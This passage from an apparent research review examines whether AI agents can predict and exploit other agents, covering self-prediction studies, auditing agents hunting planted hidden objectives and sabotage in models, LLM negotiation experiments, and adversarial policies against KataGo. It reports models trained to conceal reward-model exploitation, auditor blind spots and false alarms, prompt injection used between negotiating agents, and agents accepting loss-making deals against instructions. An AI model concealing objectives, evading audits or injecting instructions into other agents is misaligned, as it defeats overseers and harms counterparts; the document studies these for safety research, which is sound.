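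Nine models received 500 cases in each of three subjects, such as whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts, some about how likely the disease was and others about what to decide. Several decisions were the same choice in different words. For example, a model might have to recommend a test if the chance of disease was above one in three, or choose whether to take a bet that gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not. A model that maximizes its average result should recommend the test and take the bet above the same probability.

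The researchers inferred a single number from some of a model's answers, which they interpreted as the probability the model assigned to the disease, and used it to predict the model's other answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUC to answers with more than two possible values. Predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones.

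Wording also made less difference to stronger models. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when a choice was described as a bet, but this kind of difference had largely disappeared in the strongest models. An exploiter that relied on describing a deal in the most favorable terms would therefore have fewer opportunities, even as the model became more predictable. For example, a buyer that accepts every deal worth more than its price is easy to predict, but it loses nothing by following that rule.

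The prediction also depended on which conversation the answers came from. In a test of two models, Smolin and Wilder had each model reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each attempt. Differences in the reasoning accounted for about half the variation in a model's answers. Answers from one conversation still helped to predict another with the same model, but answers from the same conversation generally worked better. An exploiter that had studied a model in thousands of earlier sales could therefore still learn more about it during the next one.

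All of these were single decisions with no opponent. Smolin and Wilder also found that, for the best models, one stated probability captured more than 90 percent of the predictive value of all the answers combined. Asking for that probability would be much less useful in a negotiation, where the other side has a reason to conceal or misstate it.

### Do models predict themselves best?

An agent that suspects its counterpart runs on the same model could ask itself what it would do in the counterpart's place. How well this works depends on whether models have special knowledge of their own behavior, and most recent tests suggest they know little or nothing about it that an outsider couldn't learn from records of their past behavior.

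Models can be wrong about themselves even in simple cases. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), GPT-5.5 correctly answered 623 to a math problem, but answered 622 in nine of ten tries when the problem included a short misleading statement. Asked in a separate conversation to compare both versions, GPT-5.5 said the added statement would not change its answer. An agent that can't predict such a mistake is less able to guard against another agent that has noticed it.

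Zeng and colleagues then trained models to make these predictions and had them predict one another. Qwen3-8B was better than Llama 3.1 8B itself at predicting how often a change to the prompt would alter Llama's answers. They found an advantage for self-prediction in one pairing, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, but no consistent pattern. The predictor's capability mattered at least as much as whose behavior it predicted.

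*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also used Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. It trained each model on data about its own behavior and, separately, on data about the other's. After the same training, each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

An outside model can even predict a model's behavior better than that model can from the same information. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models that saw a record of their own measured behavior predicted how they would behave on further tests, with a correlation of 0.19 between prediction and result. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records and acting as an outside analyst, reached 0.28. Both correlations are low. Shapira and colleagues' predictor had an easier task, because it forecast more decisions in the same game rather than behavior on different tests.

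Other evidence suggests that models have some access to their own inner workings. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave predictors either a model's explanation of its own behavior or explanations by other models that had seen only its inputs and outputs. The model's own explanations were more useful in every model family, even when the other models were stronger. For models that reason before answering, the advantage could come from access to their own reasoning, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason first. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found direct signs of inner access. When he inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude Opus 4.1, the model detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time under the best conditions.

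A model may therefore have some access to how it reached a particular answer but not be the best judge of its general habits. An agent trying to exploit another agent seems to gain more from a good record of that agent's behavior than from running on the same model.

### Searching for planted quirks

The tests described so far measure prediction. Auditing agents have the harder job of working out what quirk a model has, often without being told what to look for. Developers built these agents to find hidden or unintended behavior before a model's release, but the task is also the closest available test of whether one model can diagnose another's quirks. Researchers train a quirk into a model, so they know the right answer, and then have an agent investigate it.

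Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three such agents. The first, an investigator, took on a challenge that Anthropic had earlier set for four teams of people, involving a model with a hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this.

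Three of the four human teams found the model's objective, while the investigator agent found it in 13 percent of runs under realistic conditions. The agent tended to settle on an early hypothesis and stop looking for others. When another agent pooled the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42 percent. The investigator also relied heavily on tools for searching the model's training data and examining its internal activity, and no rival in a market would have those tools.

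The second agent had an easier task because researchers told it which behavior to look for, such as sycophancy, and it wrote a test for that behavior. In 88 percent of runs, the test separated models with the behavior from models without it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the agent had trouble with subtle quirks such as self-promotion and with quirks that are hard to bring out. A trading agent that already suspected its counterpart of giving way under pressure would similarly be much better placed than one that didn't know what to look for.

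The third agent held hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviors, but only by producing many suspicious conversations that a person then had to review.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested investigators on a much larger set of models. They trained 14 quirks into Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery and deference to users who are wrong. They taught each quirk through either example conversations or documents describing the behavior, and used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. These combinations produced 56 models.

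The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, was told only that the model had some planted behavior. It could write messages, start new conversations and give the model instructions. After writing about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it listed ten guesses about the behavior, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

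With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0 percent because the continuations sometimes revealed material from the model's training. An agent negotiating a sale normally can't do this to its counterpart, so the lower figure is more relevant. Even the lower figure overstates what a buyer's agent could achieve, since it usually can't rewrite the seller's instructions or restart the negotiation at will.

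The investigator reliably identified flattery and self-promotion from conversation, because these show up in ordinary replies. It identified deference in only 17 of 64 runs. Deference is harder to detect because the investigator has to say something false and notice that the model doesn't object. Yet in a negotiation, a tendency to agree with false statements is more useful to an exploiter than a tendency to give compliments. Quirks that depend on who is asking were also hard to find. The investigator rarely discovered that one set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

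More evidence sometimes made the investigator perform worse. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it summaries of 50 earlier conversations chosen for concerning or bizarre behavior. With these summaries, it found deference in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its overall success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 percent. It relied on the summaries and asked the model about a third as many questions of its own. One model's quirk was to become steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. When the summaries described this behavior, the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

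The experiment doesn't compare these success rates with those of an investigator that lists the same ten common habits, including flattery and deference, every time. Such an investigator would sometimes be right without having learned anything about the model. All the models also had a planted quirk, so the results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in an ordinary model.

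### False alarms

A false diagnosis can hurt the exploiter. A buyer that wrongly concludes a seller gives in under pressure may push too hard and lose the deal.

In one encouraging result from Anthropic's own audits, a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide, and two harmless models are too few to measure a false-alarm rate. An auditor that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

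An auditor may have little evidence except the model's own answers. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few answers from a model and asked it to describe the model's hidden quirk or report that there was none. Claude had no list of possible quirks. For 14 of the AuditBench models, Claude identified at least the topic of the quirk 38 percent of the time from three answers to direct questions.

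Such answers can be false. Prasanna and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B the direct questions without planting any quirk in it. A judge counted 9 percent of its answers as confessions to seeking users' emotional attachment and 6.5 percent as confessions to self-promotion. When pressed to name a hidden goal, the model often made one up, such as keeping users engaged. False confessions to the other 12 quirks were rare. After the model had trained on another ordinary model's answers, no more than 1.5 percent of its answers confessed to any one of these 12. An agent that asks another about its weaknesses could be misled in the same way.

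An auditor's instructions can also lead it to report defects that don't exist. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) had language models look for defects in work done by chains of other agents. When the instructions said there was a defect, the auditor agreed in 62 percent of sound cases in one set of chains and 83 percent in another. With neutral instructions, it reported no defects in 7,996 sound cases where none of the earlier agents had raised an alarm. The study tested for errors in work rather than habits of a model, but a buyer's agent told to find the seller's weak point might make the same mistake.

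### From a forecast to a profit

None of these predictors or investigators had to make money from what they learned, and a good prediction score doesn't guarantee that any of them could have.

Suppose two agents are dividing $10,000 in the last round of a bargaining game, and both get nothing if the second agent refuses the first agent's demand. The second agent has a 95 percent chance of accepting a demand for $5,000, an 80 percent chance of accepting $6,000 and a 50 percent chance of accepting $7,000. These demands would earn the first agent an average of $4,750, $4,800 and $3,500, so it should ask for $6,000.

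Suppose a predictor puts the three probabilities at 99, 97 and 90 percent. It ranks the demands correctly, which is all that AUC measures, but its figures make $7,000 look like the best demand, with an apparent value of $6,300. An agent that trusted them would earn $1,300 less on average than it could have. Even a perfect forecast would gain the agent only $50 if it would otherwise have asked for $5,000.

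Some predictable habits are also impossible to exploit. A seller that answers every offer with "$80" is completely predictable, but a buyer that knows this must still pay $80 or go without the bicycle. The Thompson sampler, by contrast, could improve its score without predicting any of its opponent's moves.

A forecast based on past games also assumes that the counterpart will keep behaving as it did in them. The predictor never played against Shapira and colleagues' agents, so they had no reason to react to it. A buyer that uses such a forecast to demand much better terms may make offers the seller has never faced, and the seller can respond with a counteroffer, an argument or a refusal to continue.

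## Negotiation experiments between language models

When researchers told language models what their counterparts wanted, the informed side did no better on average, although this knowledge should help an agent get a better deal. In other experiments, some models regularly outbargain others, but they may simply be better negotiators.

### How knowing a counterpart's priorities should help

A party's reservation value is what it would get without a deal, so it should refuse any deal worth less. In a simple sale, this becomes a reservation price, the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will take. If a seller's agent would take as little as $40 for a bicycle and a buyer's agent would pay up to $80, a price of $60 leaves each side $20 better off than no deal. This $20 is each side's surplus. The joint gain, the sum of the two surpluses, is $40 at any price between $40 and $80, so haggling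 only decides how the two sides split it.

When agents negotiate over more than one issue, the terms of the deal can also change the size of the joint gain. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. Agent 1 gets 2 points per unit of A and 1 per unit of B, and agent 2 gets the reverse. Splitting both goods evenly gives each agent 150 points, for a joint gain of 300 if they get nothing without a deal. If agent 1 takes all of A and agent 2 takes all of B, each gets 200 points and the joint gain is 400.

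An agent that knows its counterpart's priorities can find this trade and may be able to keep most of the benefit. If agent 2 will accept any deal worth as much to it as an even split, agent 1 can offer it 75 units of B, which agent 2 values at 150 points. Agent 1 then keeps all of A and 25 units of B, which it values at 225 points.

Models often miss the trade that would help both sides. Albayaydh and Zhao had two small Llama models negotiate versions of this problem against copies of themselves. Neither agent could see the other's values. When the agents talked freely, their deals reached 75 percent of the highest possible joint gain for one model and 76 percent for the other, about what an even split gives in the example. Requiring a fixed format for offers raised the larger model's figure to 84 percent but barely changed the smaller one's.

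### Telling one side what the other wants

Cosentino and colleagues tested whether models could use such knowledge. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, negotiated the sale of a car. They had to agree on ten terms: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, car model, color, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. The researchers drew new preferences for both agents in every trial. Each agent's score for a deal was a weighted sum of the terms, rescaled so that 0 was its reservation value and 1 was its ideal deal.

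An informed agent received a list of its counterpart's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible. It also received instructions for exploiting them by demanding something in return for whatever the counterpart needed most and offering just enough to get a deal. Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 trials in each condition.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Trials without a deal |
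|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing only the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's increase is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's decrease is only 1.7 times its standard error and could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller.

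These scores cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as 0, informing the seller lowers the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31 and barely changes the buyer's, from 0.57 to 0.56. Negotiations failed more often when the seller was informed, but that difference could be due to chance.

When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, informing only the seller again raised the buyer's score (by 0.070) and again failed to help the seller, whose score fell by 0.016. Informing only the buyer slightly lowered the buyer's score and raised the seller's, but both changes were within the noise.

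The informed agents had noticed the list. Another language model read each agent's private reasoning and extracted its beliefs about the counterpart. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the counterpart's five most important terms and the direction the counterpart preferred. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70 percent of the informed buyers' beliefs were correct. This is weak evidence of detection, because the answers were in their instructions. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, so they were learning something from the conversation.

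When both sides had the information, their combined score rose from 1.10 to 1.15. In a second set of trials, deals also moved closer to the Pareto frontier, the set of deals that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. The average distance fell from 0.084 to 0.053. The agents apparently used the information to find better deals but not to claim a larger share.

### Concessions and what agents got for them

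To find out where the informed side lost its advantage, Cosentino and colleagues applied their two scores, for concessions and for the agent's own gain, to each new offer. The formula for concessions is:

c = Σ max(0, *d*Δ).

The sum covers the terms that the agent mentioned when reasoning about its counterpart. For each term, Δ is the change in the agent's offer, and *d* is 1 if the agent believes its counterpart wants more of it and −1 if less. The formula for the agent's own gain is:

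g = (1/*K*) Σ *s*Δ.

This sum covers the agent's own *K* most important terms, and *s* is 1 for terms the agent aims to increase and −1 for terms it aims to reduce.

For example, suppose a seller cares most about a high price and a late delivery date, and believes that the buyer wants a lower price. Each term is on a scale from 0 to 1. If the seller only cuts its price by 0.1, its concession is 0.1 and its own gain is (−0.1 + 0)/2 = −0.05, so the offer is accommodation. If the same offer also moves delivery later by 0.3, the seller's gain becomes (−0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.1, and the offer is a trade.

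When agents made concessions, they typically gained almost nothing or lost value themselves. If only one side had information about the other, that side tended to get less in return for its concessions. Qwen sellers moved toward what they thought buyers wanted, while Qwen buyers moved away from what they thought sellers wanted. With better information, the sellers may therefore have known more precisely what to give away. DeepSeek buyers also moved toward what they thought sellers wanted, so only the sellers behaved consistently across the two models.

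The measure of own gain makes concessions look somewhat worse than they are. An agent that concedes on price, one of its own priorities, scores below zero unless it gains elsewhere in the same offer. The measure excludes any favor the counterpart returns in its next message. But the final deals also suggest that sellers got little in return for concessions. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service plans, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the term. Sellers that conceded on the car model or interior got about the same price as sellers that didn't, differing by less than $1,000 on average.

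Cosentino and colleagues then tried to force the agents to trade concessions by requiring both to name, before each offer, something to give up, something to ask for and a package combining them. With both sides informed, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13 to 20 percent, and the completed deals were no closer to the Pareto frontier. In one negotiation, the agents proposed packages that each made sense but didn't build on each other: the buyer offered a larger down payment for a higher trade-in value, and the seller replied by offering accessories for a lower trade-in value.

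The instructions may have encouraged some of this generosity by telling every agent that making a deal was important and that it should seriously consider reasonable offers. This advice may have discouraged informed agents from pressing their advantage, but it doesn't explain the differences between the four conditions, since all of them included it. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may bargain harder.

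### Anchoring

Anchoring is the influence of the first concrete figure on the final outcome. In 123 sedan sales, Cosentino and colleagues found that the final price followed the first price anyone proposed much more closely than how much either side cared about price. An agent that cared a lot about price should have given up other terms to get a better price, but the agents rarely did so.

Earlier experiments found similar patterns in simple sales. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), the rank correlation between GPT-4's opening and final prices was 0.72, where 1 means higher openings always led to higher final prices. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) reported correlations of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so anchoring doesn't seem to disappear in more capable models.

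These correlations don't prove that the opening price caused the final one, because a seller with high costs has to open high and settle high. Ríos and colleagues tried to correct for this by rescaling each price so that 0 was the seller's cost and 1 was the buyer's maximum. But rescaling can itself create a correlation. Suppose every seller opens at 55 and every sale closes at 50. If the cost is 20 and the buyer's maximum is 60, the rescaled prices are 0.875 and 0.75. If the cost is 40 and the maximum is 80, the rescaled prices are 0.375 and 0.25. The rescaled opening and final prices rise and fall together even though neither actual price changes.

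This is a realistic concern, because Ríos and colleagues also found that sellers tended to open at round prices such as 50, whatever their costs. It applies less to Cosentino and colleagues' evidence, since all their sellers had the same price limits for a sedan. A better test would assign opening prices at random, but the models chose their own in all three experiments.

Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-4's offers tended to fall near the midpoint of the previous two offers. If a buyer bids $40, raising the seller's ask from $100 to $120 moves the midpoint from $70 to $80. A seller that knew its buyer made offers this way could profit by opening higher, but if most models do it, a high opening works without any knowledge of the particular buyer.

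A seller's habit of opening at round numbers is harder to exploit. The buyer can predict the opening price, but if the seller asks for 50 whether its cost is 20 or 40, that price reveals little about how low the seller will go.

### Which models win

Ríos and colleagues compared six models in a bargaining game over an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. Each model played 20 games in each role against every model, including itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one that tended to get more than its opponents both as buyer and as seller, and GPT-4.1 mini did worst. In another game, the two sides divided 100 units over several rounds of offers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro made the first proposal to GPT-4.1 mini, it kept an average of 83 units.

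Gemini could have achieved this without adapting to GPT-4.1 mini. An agent that makes the same high demand of everyone gets the most from whichever counterpart gives in most easily. Ríos and colleagues describe the stronger models as exploiting the weaker ones, but they compare payoffs and don't test whether the winner changed its approach for each opponent.

General skill also explains most of what Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *The Automated but Risky Game*. They had nine models haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and homes. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall and GPT-3.5 the worst. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, larger models got better deals as both buyers and sellers. The choice of seller mattered more than the choice of buyer. Changing the buyer altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5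 was the seller, while changing the seller altered it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with larger budgets settled sooner, even though they were instructed to get the lowest possible price. The sellers didn't know the budgets, but a seller that could guess a buyer's budget from how eagerly it conceded could hold out for more. The early settlements aren't evidence that any seller did this.

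*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) contains the best candidate for real adaptation. Five models played 15,000 negotiations, in which each agent knew its own reservation price but not the other's. For the 400 of 600 listings where some price would benefit both sides, the researchers measured each side's share of the joint gain in completed deals.

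As a seller, o3 got an average of 77 percent of the joint gain, and as a buyer it got 47 percent, the highest figures in both roles. It also completed the most deals. When selling, it opened at three times its reservation price, compared with about twice for the other sellers, and then gave up 55 percent of its remaining margin each round. It got 88 percent of the joint gain from Gemini 2.5 Flash but 68 percent from a copy of itself.

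Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination, in which a seller uses a series of offers to discover how much each buyer will pay. But a seller can charge different prices without learning anything about the buyers. Suppose a seller who would accept $40 for a bicycle starts at $120 and halves the gap between its price and $40 each round, asking $80, $60 and then $50. An impatient buyer accepts at $80 and a patient one waits for $60. The seller follows the same rule with both, so it fails the test for exploitation. To pass, o3 would have to change how fast it lowered its price in response to a particular buyer's behavior, and it had at most ten rounds in which to learn.

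For the other 200 listings, no price was good for both sides. As the buyer, o3 got GPT-4.1 to sell below its reservation price in 11.5 percent of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent, but never a copy of itself. This result is more worrying but has the same problem, because o3 may have either recognized the weaker sellers or pushed equally hard against every seller.

### Do results depend on the pairing?

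If a model gained its advantage by adapting to its counterparts, its ranking might change with the counterpart. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, conclude that bargaining advantage depends on which models are paired and is not a fixed property of a model. They ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, in which a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low.

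The table shows the buyer's share of the joint gain when the three companies' most capable models in the experiment negotiated with each other and with copies of themselves.

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 selling | Gemini 3 Pro selling | Qwen3-Max selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

The buyers rank in the same order regardless of which model is selling, with Qwen3-Max getting the most and GPT-5.2 the least. But Qwen3-Max is the weakest seller against every buyer. A company choosing among these models would want Qwen3-Max for buying and one of the others for selling, whichever model was on the other side.

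Liang and Xu rank Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest model in pairings of models from different companies, where its average share as a buyer was 66.7 percent, compared with about 60 percent for Qwen3-Max. But of the two, only Gemini's average includes games against Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller, because Qwen3-Max meets itself only in pairings within one company. When both faced the same seller, Qwen3-Max always got a larger share. The results therefore look more like fixed skill in a particular role than an advantage that depends on the counterpart.

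Capability had a clearer effect on the size of the joint gain than on how the agents divided it. The three companies' most capable models averaged 98.9 percent of the highest possible joint gain, and their least capable averaged 91.0 percent.

Liang and Xu also told both agents how much each one's payoff shrank per round of delay, which was 60 percent for an impatient agent and 10 percent for a patient one. When models played copies of themselves, buyers got 70.9 percent of the joint gain if only the seller was impatient and 40.2 percent if only the buyer was. In equilibrium these shares would be about 91 and 13 percent, so the buyers' share changed in the predicted direction but by only about two-fifths as much as theory predicts.

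Because both agents knew both numbers, the patient side may have exploited its counterpart's weakness, or the impatient side may have hurried to avoid its own losses. Cosentino and colleagues' design avoids this ambiguity by telling only one side.

### Tactics that work on models

The oldest results on tactics come from Bianchi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4, a model now far out of date. They instructed one copy either to pretend to be desperate and beg or to be cunning and insult its opponent, and gave the other copy no special instructions. With either persona, the copy won more often in all three games tested, and pretending to be desperate increased payoffs by as much as 20 percent.

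In a game about dividing $100, a cunning responder that used insults got more than the proposer in 82 percent of the games that didn't end in a tie, while an ordinary responder almost never did. The cunning responder's average payoff was still about $49, roughly the same as without insults, because many negotiations collapsed and left both sides with nothing.

GPT-4 also overpaid when it valued an item highly. When the most it would pay was about ten times the seller's cost, it countered the seller's opening price with a higher offer 41 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for an ordinary buyer. Telling it to be self-interested made no significant difference. A seller would hardly have to bargain with such a buyer.

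Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger test, run as a competition, in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They recruited 253 people to write instructions for a negotiating agent and ran about 120,000 negotiations between the resulting agents. Liang and Xu cite a later count of 182,812. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini, so differences in results came from the instructions and not the model. The agents bargained over an apartment lease, a job offer and the price of a chair.

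The researchers had GPT-4.5 score how warm each set of instructions was. Warm agents got less from the deals they made than colder agents did, but they reached more deals, and in the negotiations with several issues they earned more points overall. Suppose, for example, that a warm agent closes 90 percent of its negotiations for 45 points each and a cold one closes 70 percent for 55. The warm agent averages 40.5 points per negotiation and the cold one 38.5. Dominant agents got more from the deals they made.

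Some tactics had no equivalent in human negotiation. Vaccaro and colleagues highlight prompt injection, in which an agent's message contains text meant to work as an instruction to the other model. They also found that having agents reason step by step helped. The winning entry combined such methods with standard advice on preparing for a negotiation.

These tactics are mostly general. GPT-4 begged or insulted because it was instructed to, regardless of what its opponent had done. In the competition, each entrant had to use one set of instructions against all the others. Neither experiment shows that agents exploited a counterpart by choosing the right tactic for it, such as begging from models that respond to it and staying firm with the rest.

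### Does agreeableness cause early concessions?

Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to favor agreeable ones. Albayaydh and Zhao propose that this training makes agents concede too early, though they say their experiments don't test this. The idea is plausible, since many models also drop correct answers when contradicted.

Comparing a model's results as buyer and seller is one way to test whether a general tendency to please explains its weak bargaining. A model with that tendency should be weak in both roles, but several models are weak in only one. In Liang and Xu's study, Qwen3-Max was the worst seller and the best buyer. Ríos and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a strong seller but a weak buyer. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash was competitive as a seller, but as a buyer it got only 24 percent of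 the joint gain, the lowest figure.

Training might instead teach models to please customers in particular, which would make them soft negotiators only when they sell. That fits the Qwen sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' car sales, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or OpenAI's models. When OpenAI's models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyers got 40 percent of the joint gain on average, compared with 50 percent for Google's models and 70 percent for Alibaba's.

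Liang and Xu use these averages to argue that training on human ratings has no common effect, because such an effect should have shifted every company's models in the same direction. Their argument rules out a shared tendency to favor buyers but not shared agreeableness, because two equally agreeable agents would give way to each other and could still split the gain evenly.

The test without conversation is a stronger objection to the idea that models concede because of friendly or insistent messages. When the models could exchange only numbers, the differences between companies persisted, and Qwen3-Max's division of the gain didn't detectably change. Its tendency to concede as a seller therefore doesn't depend on the buyer's messages.

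Early concessions can have other causes. Bergemann and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, which roughly doubled their share of the joint gain but led to fewer deals. Further training against GPT-4.1 restored the number of deals but reversed part of the increase in their share. They blame the reward, which didn't teach the models when to walk away from a bad offer. Training that rewards closing deals can thus produce concessions even if nobody rates the model for being pleasant.

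Some apparent generosity probably results from arithmetic errors. Liang and Xu found that when models negotiated with copies of themselves, the least capable model from each company agreed to loss-making contracts in 36.2 percent (GPT-4o-mini), 20.0 percent (Qwen2.5-14B) and 2.9 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of negotiations. The most capable models never did. In 79 percent of the loss-making contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn, despite instructions to refuse such deals.

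Trained agreeableness may still contribute, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern. A direct test would compare the same model before and after training on human ratings, in both roles and with the same instructions.

### Why the experiments disagree

In all the experiments, models differed greatly as negotiators, and opening offers and the pace of concessions correlated with the final terms. Every negotiation started without a record of the counterpart's earlier deals, so no agent could learn a counterpart's habit in one sale and use it in the next.

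Cosentino and colleagues' finding that knowledge doesn't help and the finding that strong models win can both be true, because a model can be a skilled negotiator and still make poor use of facts about its counterpart. Cosentino and colleagues varied what an agent knew and kept the model the same, while the other researchers varied the model and gave all agents in a role the same kind of information. Stronger models such as o3 might have used the list of priorities better than Qwen3-235B did.

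The experiments also produced conflicting results on whether buyers or sellers have the advantage. Sellers did better in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, where they posted the first price. Buyers did better in Bianchi and colleagues' game, although the seller opened there too. When Liang and Xu varied who went first, the buyer's share barely changed, from 54.1 percent when it opened to 52.8 percent when it didn't. The choice of model and the distance between the two reservation prices matter more than who opens. Ríos and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sellers beat Claude buyers until this distance reached about 50, after which the buyers did better. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the advantage shifted to buyers at about 65. If sellers open near the same round numbers whatever the item is worth to the buyer, most of any extra value will go to the buyer.

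Zhu and colleagues found that o3 completed fewer deals than average, while Bergemann and colleagues found that it completed the most. The instructions may explain the difference. Bergemann and colleagues gave every model expert advice on how to open and when to concede, and the models made formal offers separately from their messages. Zhu and colleagues gave much briefer instructions and used another model to judge from the conversation whether the two sides had agreed.

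The findings are similarly in tension over whether being accommodating helps. Vaccaro and colleagues' warm agents reached more deals, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, reached the fewest. Warmth in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition meant friendliness and empathy in an agent's instructions, while the tournament measured how quickly an agent gave up money.

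## Opponents trained or optimised to exploit a particular agent

Researchers can freeze a copy of an agent and let an opponent practice against it thousands of times, whereas an agent in an ordinary negotiation gets one attempt at an unfamiliar counterpart. This method has exposed severe weaknesses in agents that looked strong, including a Go program that plays better than any human.

### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

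In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than the best professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs to beat it.

Each of these adversaries played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When looking ahead, the adversary used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It therefore started with a very good model of its opponent, although it had no access to the network's weights.

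The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It tricked KataGo into ending the game early, while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against passing too soon, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 percent of games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, more than enough to beat the best humans. With 10 million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

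Training the second adversary took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs, so it wins by exploiting what it learned about KataGo rather than by being the stronger player. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. This cycle shows a limit to the spinning-top picture, in which differences of style should matter less among the strongest players.

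The adversary's strategy transferred only weakly to other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, which are also superhuman. People used the strategy much more successfully. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used the ring strategy to beat several more leading programs.

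The weakness is therefore common among Go programs, although the adversary's way of reaching it was fitted to KataGo. A person can try the ring against any Go program without learning anything about that particular opponent.

### Repairs that fail against new opponents

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. But after more training against the repaired networks, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

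*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defense and two others. One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the blind spot. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

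| Defense | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

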